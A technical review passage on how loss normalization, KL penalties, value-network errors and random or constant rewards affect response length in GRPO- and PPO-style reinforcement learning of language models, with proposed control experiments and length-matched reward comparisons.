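Besides changing the loss divisor, Dr. GRPO stops dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In GRPO, that division gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves. With one correct response out of 16, the standard deviation is 0.24, so dividing by it multiplies the advantages by 4.1. With eight correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the factor is 2. If hard questions get long responses that are mostly wrong, removing this extra weight could change response length even if the loss divisor stayed the same.

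The size of the gradient changes too. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that other constants work, "with differences in gradient norm". With a cap of 3,000 tokens and responses of about 500, dividing by the cap instead of the response length makes gradients roughly six times smaller. The Adam optimizer divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a fixed factor largely cancels. A limit on the gradient norm can still make the runs differ, because it may take effect in one and never in the other.

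Four runs separate the divisor from the standard deviation:

1. GRPO unchanged.
2. A constant divisor, with the standard deviation kept.
3. Per-response normalization, with the standard deviation dropped.
4. Both changes together, which is Dr. GRPO.

Suppose the four runs end at average lengths of 900 tokens with both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, 700 without the first, 850 without the second, and 640 without either. Dropping the division by length then shortens responses by 200 tokens if the division by the standard deviation is kept and by 210 if it isn't. Dropping the division by the standard deviation shortens them by 50 or 60 tokens. If the effect of one change depended heavily on whether the other was made, no single number would describe either effect.

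The experimenter can choose M so that the gradient norm on one stored batch from the starting policy matches GRPO's. Schwab calibrates his simulations similarly, rescaling each update rule once at the start so that their first steps are the same size. The experimenter can then repeat run 2 twice, once with a divisor three times larger and once with a divisor three times smaller, to see whether scale still matters.

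Changing the divisor for GRPO's whole sum also changes how strongly the KL penalty constrains long responses. Setting the penalty to zero avoids this problem. Otherwise, the KL term should keep its old divisor in all four runs.

### Length division in PPO libraries

The five PPO code bases with a length divisor were TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the practice came from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length, so averaging over tokens means dividing by a constant. In reinforcement learning the lengths differ, so the same code weights responses unequally.

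TRL matters most for older work, because Singhal and colleagues used it for the 2023 experiments in which they attributed the growth in response length to reward models. Liu, Chen and colleagues published their survey of the code in March 2025, so the version Singhal and colleagues used has to be checked separately. If that version also divided the loss by response length, all their PPO runs did, including the length-only run.

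Even so, division could hardly have created the growth they reported. If the average reward rises with length at every length, the covariance between reward and 1/L is negative, and responses lengthen under either divisor. Their reward models came close to this case, since scores within a prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length on WebGPT. The divisor could have changed how fast responses grew but probably not whether they did. (PPO's advantages vary from token to token, so the formulas hold only roughly.)

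This problem is more likely in studies with verifiable rewards, because correctness may be only weakly related to length within a prompt, and the two covariances may then disagree. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero both reported that responses grew longer under PPO, which readers often took as a sign of emerging long reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that both projects' code divided the loss by response length, so the experiments need to be rerun with another divisor before their results count as evidence about the reward.

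The name of the library isn't enough to tell which normalization rule a run used. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls token-level normalization the default in verl, but Liu, Chen and colleagues had earlier listed verl among the libraries that divide by response length. The code may have changed in between. The rule can also depend on batching. A function that averages over all the tokens it receives normalizes at the token level when it receives several responses at once, but per response when it receives only one. Processing responses one at a time to save memory can therefore change the rule.

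A small test shows which normalization a code base uses. It passes the loss function two made-up responses of 10 and 1,000 tokens, with an advantage of 1 at every token, and computes the gradient of the objective with respect to each token's log-probability. Per-response normalization gives 1/20 for tokens in the short response and 1/2,000 for tokens in the long one. Token-level normalization gives 1/1,010 for every token, and dividing each response's loss by a constant M gives 1/(2M). The test should use the same batch splitting as the real run.

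### When removing the division lengthens responses

Liu, Yin and colleagues found the opposite effect with a different algorithm. GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) replaces GRPO's separate ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. The mean adds a factor of 1/|o|, so GSPO's gradient also weights each response by A/|o|. Their method, LUSPO (length-unbiased sequence policy optimization), cancels this factor by multiplying each response's loss by its length.

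Responses to validation problems were longer under LUSPO, which omits the division, than under GSPO. They averaged 3,940 tokens against 2,611 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and 11,014 against 6,757 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model that activates only part of its network for each token. Accuracy was also higher, with the smaller model averaging 41.3% over four mathematics benchmarks under LUSPO and 37.3% under GSPO.

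This fits the bottom row of the table, where lengths vary mostly among correct responses and division shortens them. It doesn't prove that explanation, because Liu, Yin and colleagues don't report how much length varied among responses to the same prompt. Multiplying each loss by thousands of tokens also enlarges the gradient, and they list a single learning rate for all their runs, so this comparison has the same problem of scale as the one between GRPO and Dr. GRPO.

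The divisor can't explain why GRPO lengthened the responses of their vision-language model while GSPO shortened them. The two losses have the same gradient for the first update on a batch and diverge only afterwards, when their different ratios and clipping rules take effect. Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the shortening to clipping. GSPO clips a whole response at once, and their settings allow a ratio to fall by 0.002 but to rise by 0.0025. Wrong responses, whose ratios fall, reach their limit sooner, so the update comes mostly from correct responses. That resembles the run on correct responses alone, where dividing by length shortened the average response to 1,064 tokens.

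They also claim that a high success rate shortens responses and a low one lengthens them, because dividing by length favours short responses when they are correct and long ones when they are incorrect. This does not follow with a group-mean baseline. Correct responses make up a share p of the group and each have an advantage of 1 − p, which totals p(1 − p). Incorrect responses have the same total with a minus sign. The two totals cancel at any success rate unless something such as clipping removes part of one. They also note that the two contributions roughly balance in a single GRPO step.

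### The case against token-level normalization

Huang and colleagues object to dropping per-response normalization for a different reason. Under the token-level rule, a long response contributes more terms than a short one, so the balance between positive and negative terms depends on length, an effect they call sign-length coupling. In the group of four, the correct response contributes 0.75 × 200 = 150 and the three wrong ones 0.25 × 4,200 = 1,050, seven times as much. Their alternative, Balanced Aggregation, averages over the tokens of the correct and incorrect responses separately, then weights each average by its share of the responses. In the example, each side then has a total weight of 0.1875.

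As evidence, they show that the token-level loss stays well above zero during training, while the loss stays close to zero under the other two rules. These curves follow from arithmetic. When every ratio is 1, the token-level objective equals

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |o_i|\,A_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, L)}{\mathrm{mean}(L)}$$

with the covariance and the mean taken over the group. In the example it is (150 − 1,050)/4,400 = −0.20, so the loss, which has the opposite sign, is +0.20. A loss above zero therefore shows that wrong responses are longer than correct ones to the same prompts. Under per-response normalization the same quantity is the average advantage, which is always 0. The curves are useful as a free running measure of the covariance within prompts, but they don't show that the token-level gradient points in a worse direction.

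Their accuracy results are better evidence, though mixed. They trained two models with all three rules on 53,000 mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks at the last step. Qwen3-1.7B reached 46.1% with per-response normalization, 43.5% with token-level normalization and 46.4% with Balanced Aggregation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 31.7%, 32.9% and 33.2%. They explain the reversed order of the first two rules by differences between the models. The 7B model's response lengths varied more, which hurts per-response normalization, while the 1.7B model had a larger gap between correct and wrong answers, which hurts token-level normalization. The differences in accuracy are small, and they don't report the spread between seeds.

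Huang and colleagues compare accuracy, so they do not show which rule produces longer responses. They also group Dr. GRPO with token-level normalization, although it divides by a fixed number. The complaint about coupling applies to both rules, since both weight the tokens within a group equally. With a constant divisor, however, a prompt's total length does not affect its weight.

### Opposite advice from Ring-Zero

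Tang and colleagues chose how to normalize the loss in order to control response length. In the first stage of training, they summed over all tokens without dividing by length, because base models write short responses and the team wanted longer ones. They reasoned that long correct responses would then "accumulate stronger gradient signals". Responses grew until the team considered them too long. In the second stage, they divided by each response's length to stop the growth, although Liu, Chen and colleagues blame this same division for making responses longer.

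Their reasoning leaves out long wrong responses, which also add more terms to the update, and those terms push toward shorter responses. With a constant divisor, the idealized formula predicts growth in length only where correct responses are longer than wrong ones to the same prompt. That may have been true of their base model, which had to learn to write out its reasoning before it could solve anything. If so, the growth in the first stage came from the reward, and the undivided loss allowed it.

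Dividing the loss by response length can still stop such growth. Suppose two responses reach the same correct answer, but one adds 2,000 tokens of needless checking. Without division, both have the same advantage. With division, the shorter response has the larger effective advantage. This weakens the kind of growth that Tang and colleagues wanted to end, in which correct responses get longer even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

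The two recommendations therefore address different patterns of length. A constant divisor stops long wrong answers from receiving a weaker penalty per token, while per-response normalization discourages long correct ones. Which rule gives shorter responses in a new run depends on whether length varies more among wrong answers or correct ones. An experimenter can use the covariances of reward with L and with 1/L to predict this before choosing a rule.

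The runs by Tang and colleagues can't confirm any of this, because they changed several things along with the divisor. Between the stages, they trained a fresh copy of the base model on shortened versions of the first stage's responses, and in the second stage they also removed the KL penalty.

They also compared four algorithms on their smaller model with the same data and learning rate. Length grew faster under DAPO and under CISPO, the clipped importance-sampling method they adopted for their first stage, than under GRPO. It grew little under GSPO. These results are consistent with their view of the token-level loss, but the algorithms also clip differently, and they attribute the faster growth to stronger updates on unlikely tokens. They would have had to run one algorithm twice, changing only the divisor, to isolate its effect.

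### Whether a loss can be neutral to length

"Unbiased" means different things in these papers. Liu, Chen and colleagues mean that the average gradient points towards higher expected reward. A gradient that is unbiased in this sense can still change response length. With a constant divisor, it does so wherever correct and wrong responses to a prompt differ in average length. Cancelling that change would require weighting the responses differently, and the update would then no longer follow the gradient of expected reward.

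Ding, Zhang and colleagues argue for a general version of this conflict in a 2026 preprint, *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*. According to Schwab, they study whether a correct gradient can be neutral to length for different classes of policy. He adds that a biased gradient can still improve the policy. The conflict means that no divisor gives an experimenter a run in which the optimizer has no effect on length. A constant divisor comes closest to a reference point, because the growth in length that remains under it follows the reward.

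Dividing by length can also lower accuracy, at least for a while. Schwab constructs a policy with three outcomes: a 100-step failure with probability 10%, a one-step success with probability 10%, and a 100-step success with probability 80%. Dividing by length reinforces the one-step success so strongly that it takes probability from the long success, and failure becomes more likely. For this policy, failure becomes more likely only if the short success is at least about 33 times shorter than the other outcomes.

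He then simulated training on a small branching task with 32 seeds. The average score started at 0.855. After 512 sampled responses, it had risen by 0.021 without division and fallen by 0.004 with it. After 8,192 responses, the divided update was ahead, at 0.971 against 0.955. These constructed systems are far simpler than a language model, but a comparison of divisors that stops early could favour the rule that does worse in a longer run. Each run should therefore continue until both reward and length have levelled off.

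## Runs with a constant or a random reward

The controls so far change one feature of the reward or of the loss. A more drastic control gives every response the same reward or sets each reward by a coin toss, so the reward doesn't depend on what the policy wrote. Any systematic change in length then has to come from elsewhere in the setup, such as the regularizers, the value network or the clipping.

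A run with a constant or random reward is a useful test only if the setup can still change the policy when the reward carries no information. With a constant reward, GRPO barely changes the policy, while PPO can still change it a lot.

### What a constant reward leaves active

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, so a constant reward makes every advantage zero. The policy-gradient term is then zero however the loss is normalized, which means a constant-reward run can't show whether dividing each response's loss by its length makes responses longer. It can show the effect of the regularizers alone, because only the KL penalty and any entropy bonus (a term that encourages varied token choices) remain in the loss.

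If those are off as well, the gradient is zero and the policy shouldn't change, although details of the code can break this. In their review of 58 studies of errors in verifiable rewards, *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that DAPO discards groups in which every response earns the same reward. Under a constant reward it would discard every group and never fill a batch, so the experimenter has to turn this filter off. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, should also be zero. If the code adds the decay to the gradient before Adam rescales it, every parameter moves towards zero by about the full learning rate at each step, however small the decay setting.

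Ordinary runs also contain many groups of responses that all get the same reward. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0 for any response over a fixed length. At the start, all 16 responses scored 0 for nearly half of the prompts. Later, all 16 scored 1 for close to 40% of prompts.

PPO behaves differently because its baseline comes from the value network, which can be wrong. PPO usually computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Write V(s_t) for the value network's estimate just before token t. With no discounting of rewards, the advantage is

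$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back an error at one token counts for earlier tokens. The reward r arrives only at the last token.

Suppose the value network gives the same estimate v at every position. All the errors δ are then zero except the last, which is r − v, and a token that comes d tokens before the end has the advantage

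$$\hat{A} = \lambda^{d}\,(r - v)$$

With r = −0.5, v = 0 and λ = 0.95, the stop token gets an advantage of −0.5, a token 20 places earlier gets −0.18, and one 100 places earlier gets −0.003. If the policy stops at a given position, that choice gets −0.5. If it instead writes another 400 tokens, the choice to continue gets almost 0. The update therefore makes stopping less likely, even though both responses earned the same reward.

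With a reward of +0.5, the signs flip and responses should get shorter. With λ = 1, stopping and continuing get the same advantage, so this effect disappears. Dividing each response's loss by its length |o| would still push on length, because the average gradient is then (r − v) times the gradient of the average of 1/|o|. If the value network has learned the constant, so that v = r, every advantage is zero and the updates don't push on length.

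### PPO on four problems the model never solved

In the PPO run mentioned earlier, Fatemi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four unsolved problems from OlympiadBench. They set λ to 0.95 and describe the terminal reward as a constant −0.5. Responses grew longer as the policy loss fell, which they call direct evidence that minimizing the loss is the main cause of the growth.

The direction of the result matches the calculation above. But the reward may not have been constant, because the scoring rule gave −1 instead of −0.5 to a response without a boxed answer. This model's wrong answers to AIME problems were already long, so some responses to harder problems could easily have hit the 20,000-token cap before giving a boxed answer.

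If long responses hit the length cap and scored −1, the reward favoured shorter ones, and responses grew in spite of it. If some short responses ended without a boxed answer, the reward favoured continuing until there was one. Fatemi and colleagues report neither the share of responses that hit the cap nor the share without a boxed answer, so we can't tell which of these applied. They do report that the reward stayed at −0.5 at every step of a later PPO run on OlympiadBench problems with λ = 1. An experimenter can avoid the problem by replacing the scoring function with one that returns the same number for every response, which also removes the need for problems that the model can't solve.

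### The theorem about PPO's average loss

Fatemi and colleagues explain the growth with a theorem about the PPO loss averaged over a response's T tokens. It assumes that the reward arrives at the last token and that the value after that token is zero. Write R = r − V(s_{T−1}) for the last error, and suppose every earlier error is at most ε in size. Then

$$L_{\text{avg}} \propto \begin{cases} -\dfrac{R}{T(1-\lambda)} + O\!\left(\dfrac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda}\right) & \lambda < 1 \\[2ex] -R + O\!\left(\dfrac{\epsilon\, T}{2}\right) & \lambda = 1 \end{cases}$$

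The proof adds up the advantages of all the tokens. The last error appears in each one, multiplied by λ once for each token in between, so its total weight is 1 + λ + λ² + …, which for a long response is about 1/(1 − λ), or 20 when λ = 0.95. Dividing by the response length T gives the main term. With R = −0.5, the average loss is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. The paper concludes that PPO favours longer responses when the reward is negative and, by the same formula, shorter ones when it is positive.

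That conclusion doesn't follow from the formula alone, because the optimizer never differentiates the loss with respect to T. It changes the probabilities of tokens in responses the model has already sampled. The formula implies that the loss falls whenever responses get longer, so the correlation they observed between loss and length would have appeared even if something else had lengthened the responses. The argument from the advantages of stopping and continuing supports their conclusion better, because it concerns the gradient.

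The bound on the error term is also loose. The main term determines the sign of the loss only if ε is smaller than |R|/T, which is 0.00005 per token for a response of 10,000 tokens with R = −0.5. If the network's estimate drifts by 0.5 between the start and the end of that response, the average change per token equals this limit.

The theorem also assumes that R has the same sign as r, which means that the value network has not caught up with the reward. Fatemi and colleagues argue that it never fully does. A new value network starts near zero and moves towards the true return, while a penalty holds it close to its previous values, so they expect it to settle between zero and the true return. But the penalty ties the network to its own recent estimates rather than to zero, and those estimates move as it learns, so the penalty should slow the learning without stopping it. A constant is about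 the easiest function for a network to learn, so the push on length should fade as v approaches −0.5.

Some PPO code would keep the effect from fading. A common step subtracts the batch average from the token advantages and divides by their standard deviation, which scales the advantages back up to their usual size however small the value network's errors become.

At λ = 1, the formula doesn't agree with what Fatemi and colleagues observed. They report that the value network's training targets grew exponentially from around step 100. The target for a token is its advantage plus the current estimate V(s_t). At λ = 1 the errors in the sum cancel in pairs, which leaves

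$$\hat{A}_t + V(s_t) = \big(r - V(s_t)\big) + V(s_t) = r$$

so every target should have been exactly −0.5. One possible explanation is that the code didn't set the value after the last token to zero, as the theorem does, but used the network's own estimate there. The network would then be chasing targets that depend on its own output. If the run at λ = 0.95 shared that code, the last error would have stayed near r however well the network had learned, and the push towards longer responses would never have faded. Anyone repeating the experiment should check how their code handles the end of a response, and log the value estimate at the last token next to the length.

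### GRPO on unsolved problems and the pull of the KL penalty

Fatemi and colleagues also trained the same model with GRPO on four OlympiadBench problems. Every response scored 0, so the advantages were zero, and they report that the policy loss stayed at zero too. The model quickly converged to responses of fewer than 80 tokens. They attribute this to the KL penalty, reasoning that it is probably lower for shorter responses.

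There are reasons to doubt that explanation. When training begins, the policy is identical to the reference model and the penalty is zero for responses of any length, so something else has to move the policy first. After that, the penalty should pull the policy back towards the reference model, which wrote long responses.

The idea that short responses get a smaller KL penalty fits PPO better than GRPO, because PPO adds up the penalties over a response, while GRPO averages them. Suppose the policy has drifted by an average of 0.001 nats per token and the KL coefficient is 0.04. A response of 1,000 tokens then loses 0.04 points and one of 10,000 tokens loses 0.4, which is nearly as much as the reward in the PPO experiment.

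The way the code estimates the penalty also matters. It has only the sampled tokens to work with, and there are two usual formulas. With x for the log of the reference model's probability of a token divided by the policy's, they are

$$k_1 = -x, \qquad k_2 = e^{x} - x - 1$$

k₁ and k₂ both average to the KL divergence. At the starting model, x is 0 and the gradient of k₂ is zero for every token, but the gradient of k₁ is not. Minimizing β·k₁ has the same effect as giving every token an advantage of −β. This effect averages out over responses when the loss is divided by a constant, but dividing each response's loss by its length |o| makes the penalty lower the average of 1/|o|. Responses then get longer even though the reward is constant, whereas Fatemi and colleagues saw the opposite.

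The collapse could also have started as noise. When the only gradient left is tiny, Adam can rescale it into steps of roughly normal size in meaningless directions. Fatemi and colleagues don't report the KL coefficient or how many seeds they ran, and one caption describes the collapsed quantity as the minimum response length. If the plot shows the shortest response in each batch, the average may have fallen much less. Repeating the run with the KL coefficient at zero would test their explanation directly. If responses still collapse, the penalty isn't the cause.

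GRPO's policy loss can also vanish when the model solves every problem every time, as happened when Fatemi and colleagues trained on eight problems from the MATH dataset. In a related run, response length fell during the first half of training, then both length and accuracy fluctuated.

### Why a random reward gives no push on average

A random reward keeps GRPO's loss active because responses in a group earn different scores. The usual version gives each response 1 or 0 with equal probability. The average effect of the first update on each batch is zero under every normalization rule, so a random reward is not a good way to expose per-response normalization, even though division by length affects the loss again.

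Take one prompt with G sampled responses, and let w_i be any weight that depends only on the responses. It could be 1/|o_i|, one over the group's total tokens, or a constant. At the first update the clip has no effect, so the average over all the possible coin tosses is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)\ \Big|\ o_1, \dots, o_G\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i\, \mathbb{E}[A_i]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q) = 0$$

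The weights and gradients can be factored out of the average because the coins don't depend on the responses. The coin is flipped the same way for every response, so all the advantages have the same average. That average, 𝔼[A_i], is zero because the advantages within a group always add up to zero. The result holds for a coin with any bias, and also if the code divides by the group's standard deviation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, prove a stronger version for a fair coin, in which positive and negative advantages of any given size are equally likely.

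Flat length in a random-reward run doesn't rule out per-response normalization as a cause of length growth under the real reward. Dividing by length multiplies each advantage by 1/|o|, which can shift average length only if the advantages are related to length. In the earlier example where only wrong answers varied in length, responses grew because the short wrong answers lost more probability than the long ones. A random reward penalizes short answers as often as it rewards them, so this effect averages out.

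Dividing by length does change the noise. Suppose a group has one response of 200 tokens and one of 2,000, and the short one randomly gets the higher reward. With per-response normalization, each of its tokens gets a weight of 0.5/200 = 0.0025 before the average over the group, and each token of the long response gets −0.00025. If the long response gets the higher reward, both signs flip. Each token's weight therefore averages zero over many random rewards, but the weights in the short response are ten times as large. Length may vary more between seeds under one normalization rule than under another, even if it is the same on average.

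PPO doesn't have this protection. A reward set by a fair coin flip averages 0.5, so while a new value network's estimates are near zero, the reward acts like a constant +0.5 with noise added. With λ below 1, responses should get shorter until the network has learned the average.

### What can still drift

An average update of zero at the start of each batch doesn't mean that length stays put over hundreds of steps.

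Random updates accumulate. They change the probability of stopping by some factor, so length tends to change by a factor too. If responses start at an average of 1,000 tokens, then double in length in half of the seeds and halve in the other half, the mean over seeds becomes 1,250 tokens. This looks like 25% growth even though nothing favours long responses. Comparing medians, or the logarithm of length, avoids this problem. A random reward also doesn't correct a run that has drifted. A policy that stops producing the stop token gives fewer correct answers, which lowers a verifiable reward but leaves the average random reward unchanged.

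Clipping can add a drift of its own on the later passes over a batch, once some tokens have reached the clip. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, work out what remains. For a token with ratio ρ, if the advantage is equally likely to be +A or −A, the clipped objective averages

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,|A|\; D(\rho)$$

where D(ρ) is the distance from ρ to the clipping interval. Inside the interval this is zero. Outside it, the gradient pulls the token's probability back towards its old value. They add that the formula holds for a fixed policy, whereas in training the ratios after the first update depend on how the coins fell.

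This pull doesn't favor longer or shorter responses, but the clipping limits may. With the usual setting of 0.2, a token's probability can rise by about 20% on one batch and fall by about 20% on another. A token that does both ends at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its old probability, and after ten such pairs it is down to about two thirds. Rare tokens reach the limits most easily, so over time they should lose probability to common ones. Consistent with this, when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

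In experiments with a real reward, Liu, Dong and colleagues found that about 1% of tokens were clipped, and that these were largely words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are more frequent in longer reasoning. If clipping slowly makes these words rarer under a random reward, responses should get shorter. Counting these words in a random-reward run would test this, as would changing the clip limits. Plesner and colleagues used limits of 0.20 downwards and 0.28 upwards, which give a product of 1.28 × 0.8 = 1.024, so these words should become more common instead. The effect may be tiny in either case, since Chen and colleagues found that no more than 0.2% of tokens were clipped in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

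### The dispute over random rewards and accuracy

Most work on random rewards has measured accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, against 29.1 points with true rewards. They suggested that clipping explains the gain, because it lets the probabilities of already likely tokens rise by more in absolute terms, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies. Wu and colleagues found signs that MATH500 was in the training data of Qwen's mathematics models, and suspected that random rewards mainly reinforced memorized answers. Oertell and colleagues found no consistent gain, but they used a cap of 1,024 tokens, a lower learning rate and different training problems.

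Chen and colleagues tested the clipping explanation by turning clipping off. Accuracy on MATH500 often improved without clipping and could decline with it, which is evidence against clipping as the source of the gain. They also argue against contamination, because a distilled Llama model and QwQ-32B improved as well. The Llama evidence is uncertain because the paper treats the Llama family as uncontaminated in one place but describes the model's base and teacher as contaminated on MATH500 in another. They propose that when a model is usually right, random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers.

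Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that explanation with a paired design. They took two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, after training had moved to more task-focused text. They sampled and stored responses from each checkpoint, then trained both checkpoints on both sets with the same random rewards and identical starting LoRA weights. They ran 16 replicates of 500 updates each. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems.

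| Responses from | Model trained | Start | Best of 16 runs | Mean gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 points |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 points |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same responses and the same coin-toss rewards, so the quality of the sampled responses can't fully explain the gains. Mao and colleagues also saw gains on synthetically generated problems, which they take as evidence that contamination isn't the full explanation either.

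The gains varied widely between runs. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points of mean gain across the 16 runs. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points each on average. Someone who had trained only three seeds would most likely have concluded that nothing happened.

These experiments provide very little evidence about response length. In their main results, Chen and colleagues plot accuracy, entropy and the share of clipped tokens, but not response length. Mao and colleagues also report accuracies for their paired comparison. Length might be relevant to the dispute over accuracy, though. If random updates happen to shorten a policy's responses, more responses will finish before the length cap, and accuracy can rise with no improvement in reasoning.

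The paired design suits the length question because an experimenter can store one set of responses and one set of coin tosses, then train the same starting model on them twice, once with per-response normalization and once with a constant divisor. Both runs use the same data, so the difference between them comes from the loss. Because the stored responses never change, the experimenter has to measure length on new responses sampled at each checkpoint.

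### Adding noise to a real reward

Noise can also weaken a real reward to varying degrees. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B to write short Python programs, with unit tests as the verifier. In one condition, each group of responses had a 10% chance of having all its test results inverted. Median response length fell during training for both models, along similar curves with and without the noise. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that noise has no effect on length.

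Inverting every reward in a group from r to 1 − r reverses the sign of every advantage in that group. If a share p of groups is inverted, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the original, or 80% of it at p = 0.1. We would therefore expect similar curves with and without the inversion, whether the reward or the optimizer was shortening responses.

Inverting a larger fraction p of the rewards would be more informative. If the reward is responsible, the early change in length should shrink in proportion to 1 − 2p and vanish at p = 0.5. Any change left at p = 0.5 would have another cause. The comparison has to use the first steps of training, because a model trained on partly inverted rewards can catch up later. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500 with rewards inverted on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards.

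Plesner and colleagues trained with p up to 0.5, but the noise never inverted the −0.25 score for a response without a code block. Even at p = 0.5, when test results don't affect the average reward, a response that ran out of tokens before writing any code scored below the rest. That favours responses short enough to finish, so this setup would still shorten responses. To use the noise level as a length control, the experimenter also has to invert the −0.25 penalty.

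Their GRPO loss divided by each response's length and had no KL penalty, yet responses got shorter, so dividing by length is not enough to make responses grow. The early responses contained long, repetitive reasoning that used up the token budget before an answer, which would lead the reward to favour shorter ones.

### Recommended settings

These are the runs worth doing and what to expect if only the mechanisms described here are at work.

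| Run | What is still active | Expected change in length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, constant reward, no KL penalty | Nothing | None |
| GRPO, constant reward, KL penalty on | The penalty and numerical noise | None with k₂; longer with k₁ and per-response normalization |
| PPO, reward −0.5, new value network, λ = 0.95 | Errors in the value network | Longer, until the network catches up |
| PPO, reward +0.5, new value network, λ = 0.95 | Errors in the value network | Shorter, until the network catches up |
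| PPO, either sign, trained value network | Small errors in the value network | Little or none |
| GRPO, random reward, no KL penalty | Noise and clipping | None from the first update on each batch; unknown later |

The top run tests the code. If length changes by more than the evaluation noise, something is wrong or an unlisted regularizer is on, and the other runs aren't worth starting until the cause is clear.

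- Sign of the constant. Under GRPO it makes no difference. Under PPO, run both −0.5 and +0.5. The gap between them is about twice the effect of either one, and any drift that doesn't depend on the sign cancels. If both lengthen responses, the value network isn't the reason.
- KL penalty. Turn it off first, then on, with everything else the same. Record which estimate the code uses and whether it subtracts the penalty from the reward or adds it to the loss.
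- Value network. For the trained condition, freeze the policy and train the value network on the constant reward until its estimate is within about 1% of that constant at every position, then unfreeze the policy. In all PPO runs, log the estimate at the last token. If length keeps growing after r − v has reached zero, check whether the code rescales the advantages.
- λ and the divisor. Repeat the −0.5 run with λ = 1, with and without division by response length. The gradient argument predicts growth only with the division, while the theorem's main term at λ = 1 doesn't depend on length at all.
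- Seeds. Random rewards need more than the minimum of three per condition, because a few runs may drift a long way. If one run in 16 does, three seeds have an 18% chance of including such a run and 16 seeds have a 64% chance. Show every run, not only the mean.

Training random-reward runs in pairs reduces the compute needed to measure drift in length. For each seed, the experimenter trains a second copy on the same stored responses with every coin toss inverted. At the first update the two copies get exactly opposite advantages, so averaging the change in log length over the pair largely cancels the random part. After many updates, the drift from clipping and Adam remains, and the experimenter can use several pairs to check whether it has a consistent direction.

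## Comparing policies at equal length

A comparison at equal length works on existing policies, whereas testing a length-only reward, a debiased reward or a new loss divisor requires new training runs. The comparison estimates how much of a policy's gain in quality would remain if its responses were only as long as the SFT model's. It can't show why responses got longer, because two policies may start writing longer responses for different reasons and end up writing the same text.

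### Sorting responses by length

Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses of the SFT model and the PPO policy into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the two policies' average rewards within each bucket. Their non-length reward gain (NRG) averages these differences, weighting each bucket b by the number of responses n it holds from both policies together:

$$\text{NRG} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,\big(\bar{R}_b^{\text{PPO}} - \bar{R}_b^{\text{SFT}}\big)}{\sum_b n_b}$$

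Dividing NRG by the total gain in reward, ΔR, gives the share of the gain that doesn't come from the shift to longer responses. Here is a made-up example with 100 responses from each policy:

| Length in tokens | SFT model: responses, mean reward | PPO policy: responses, mean reward | Gain within the bucket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80–99 | 60, 0.0 | 20, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100–119 | 30, 0.3 | 30, 0.4 | 0.1 |
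| 120–139 | 10, 0.6 | 50, 0.6 | 0.0 |

The SFT model's average reward is 0.15 and the PPO policy's is 0.46, so the total gain is 0.31. NRG is (80 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.1 + 60 × 0)/200 = 0.11, or 35% of the total. The other 0.20 comes from moving responses into longer buckets, where rewards were already higher.

The 35% depends on the weights. Using only the SFT model's counts gives 0.15, or 48% of the gain, and using only the PPO policy's counts gives 0.07, or 23%. Pooling the counts is a reasonable compromise, but the share still depends on the weights, so we can't conclude much from a modest difference in share between two datasets.

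These are the published figures:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total reward gain, standard PPO | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share left at equal length, standard PPO | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Share left at equal length, higher KL coefficient | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, almost all of PPO's gain under this reward model came from writing longer responses. The share of the gain that did not come from length was much larger on Stack, probably because the SFT model's responses there had little room to get longer.

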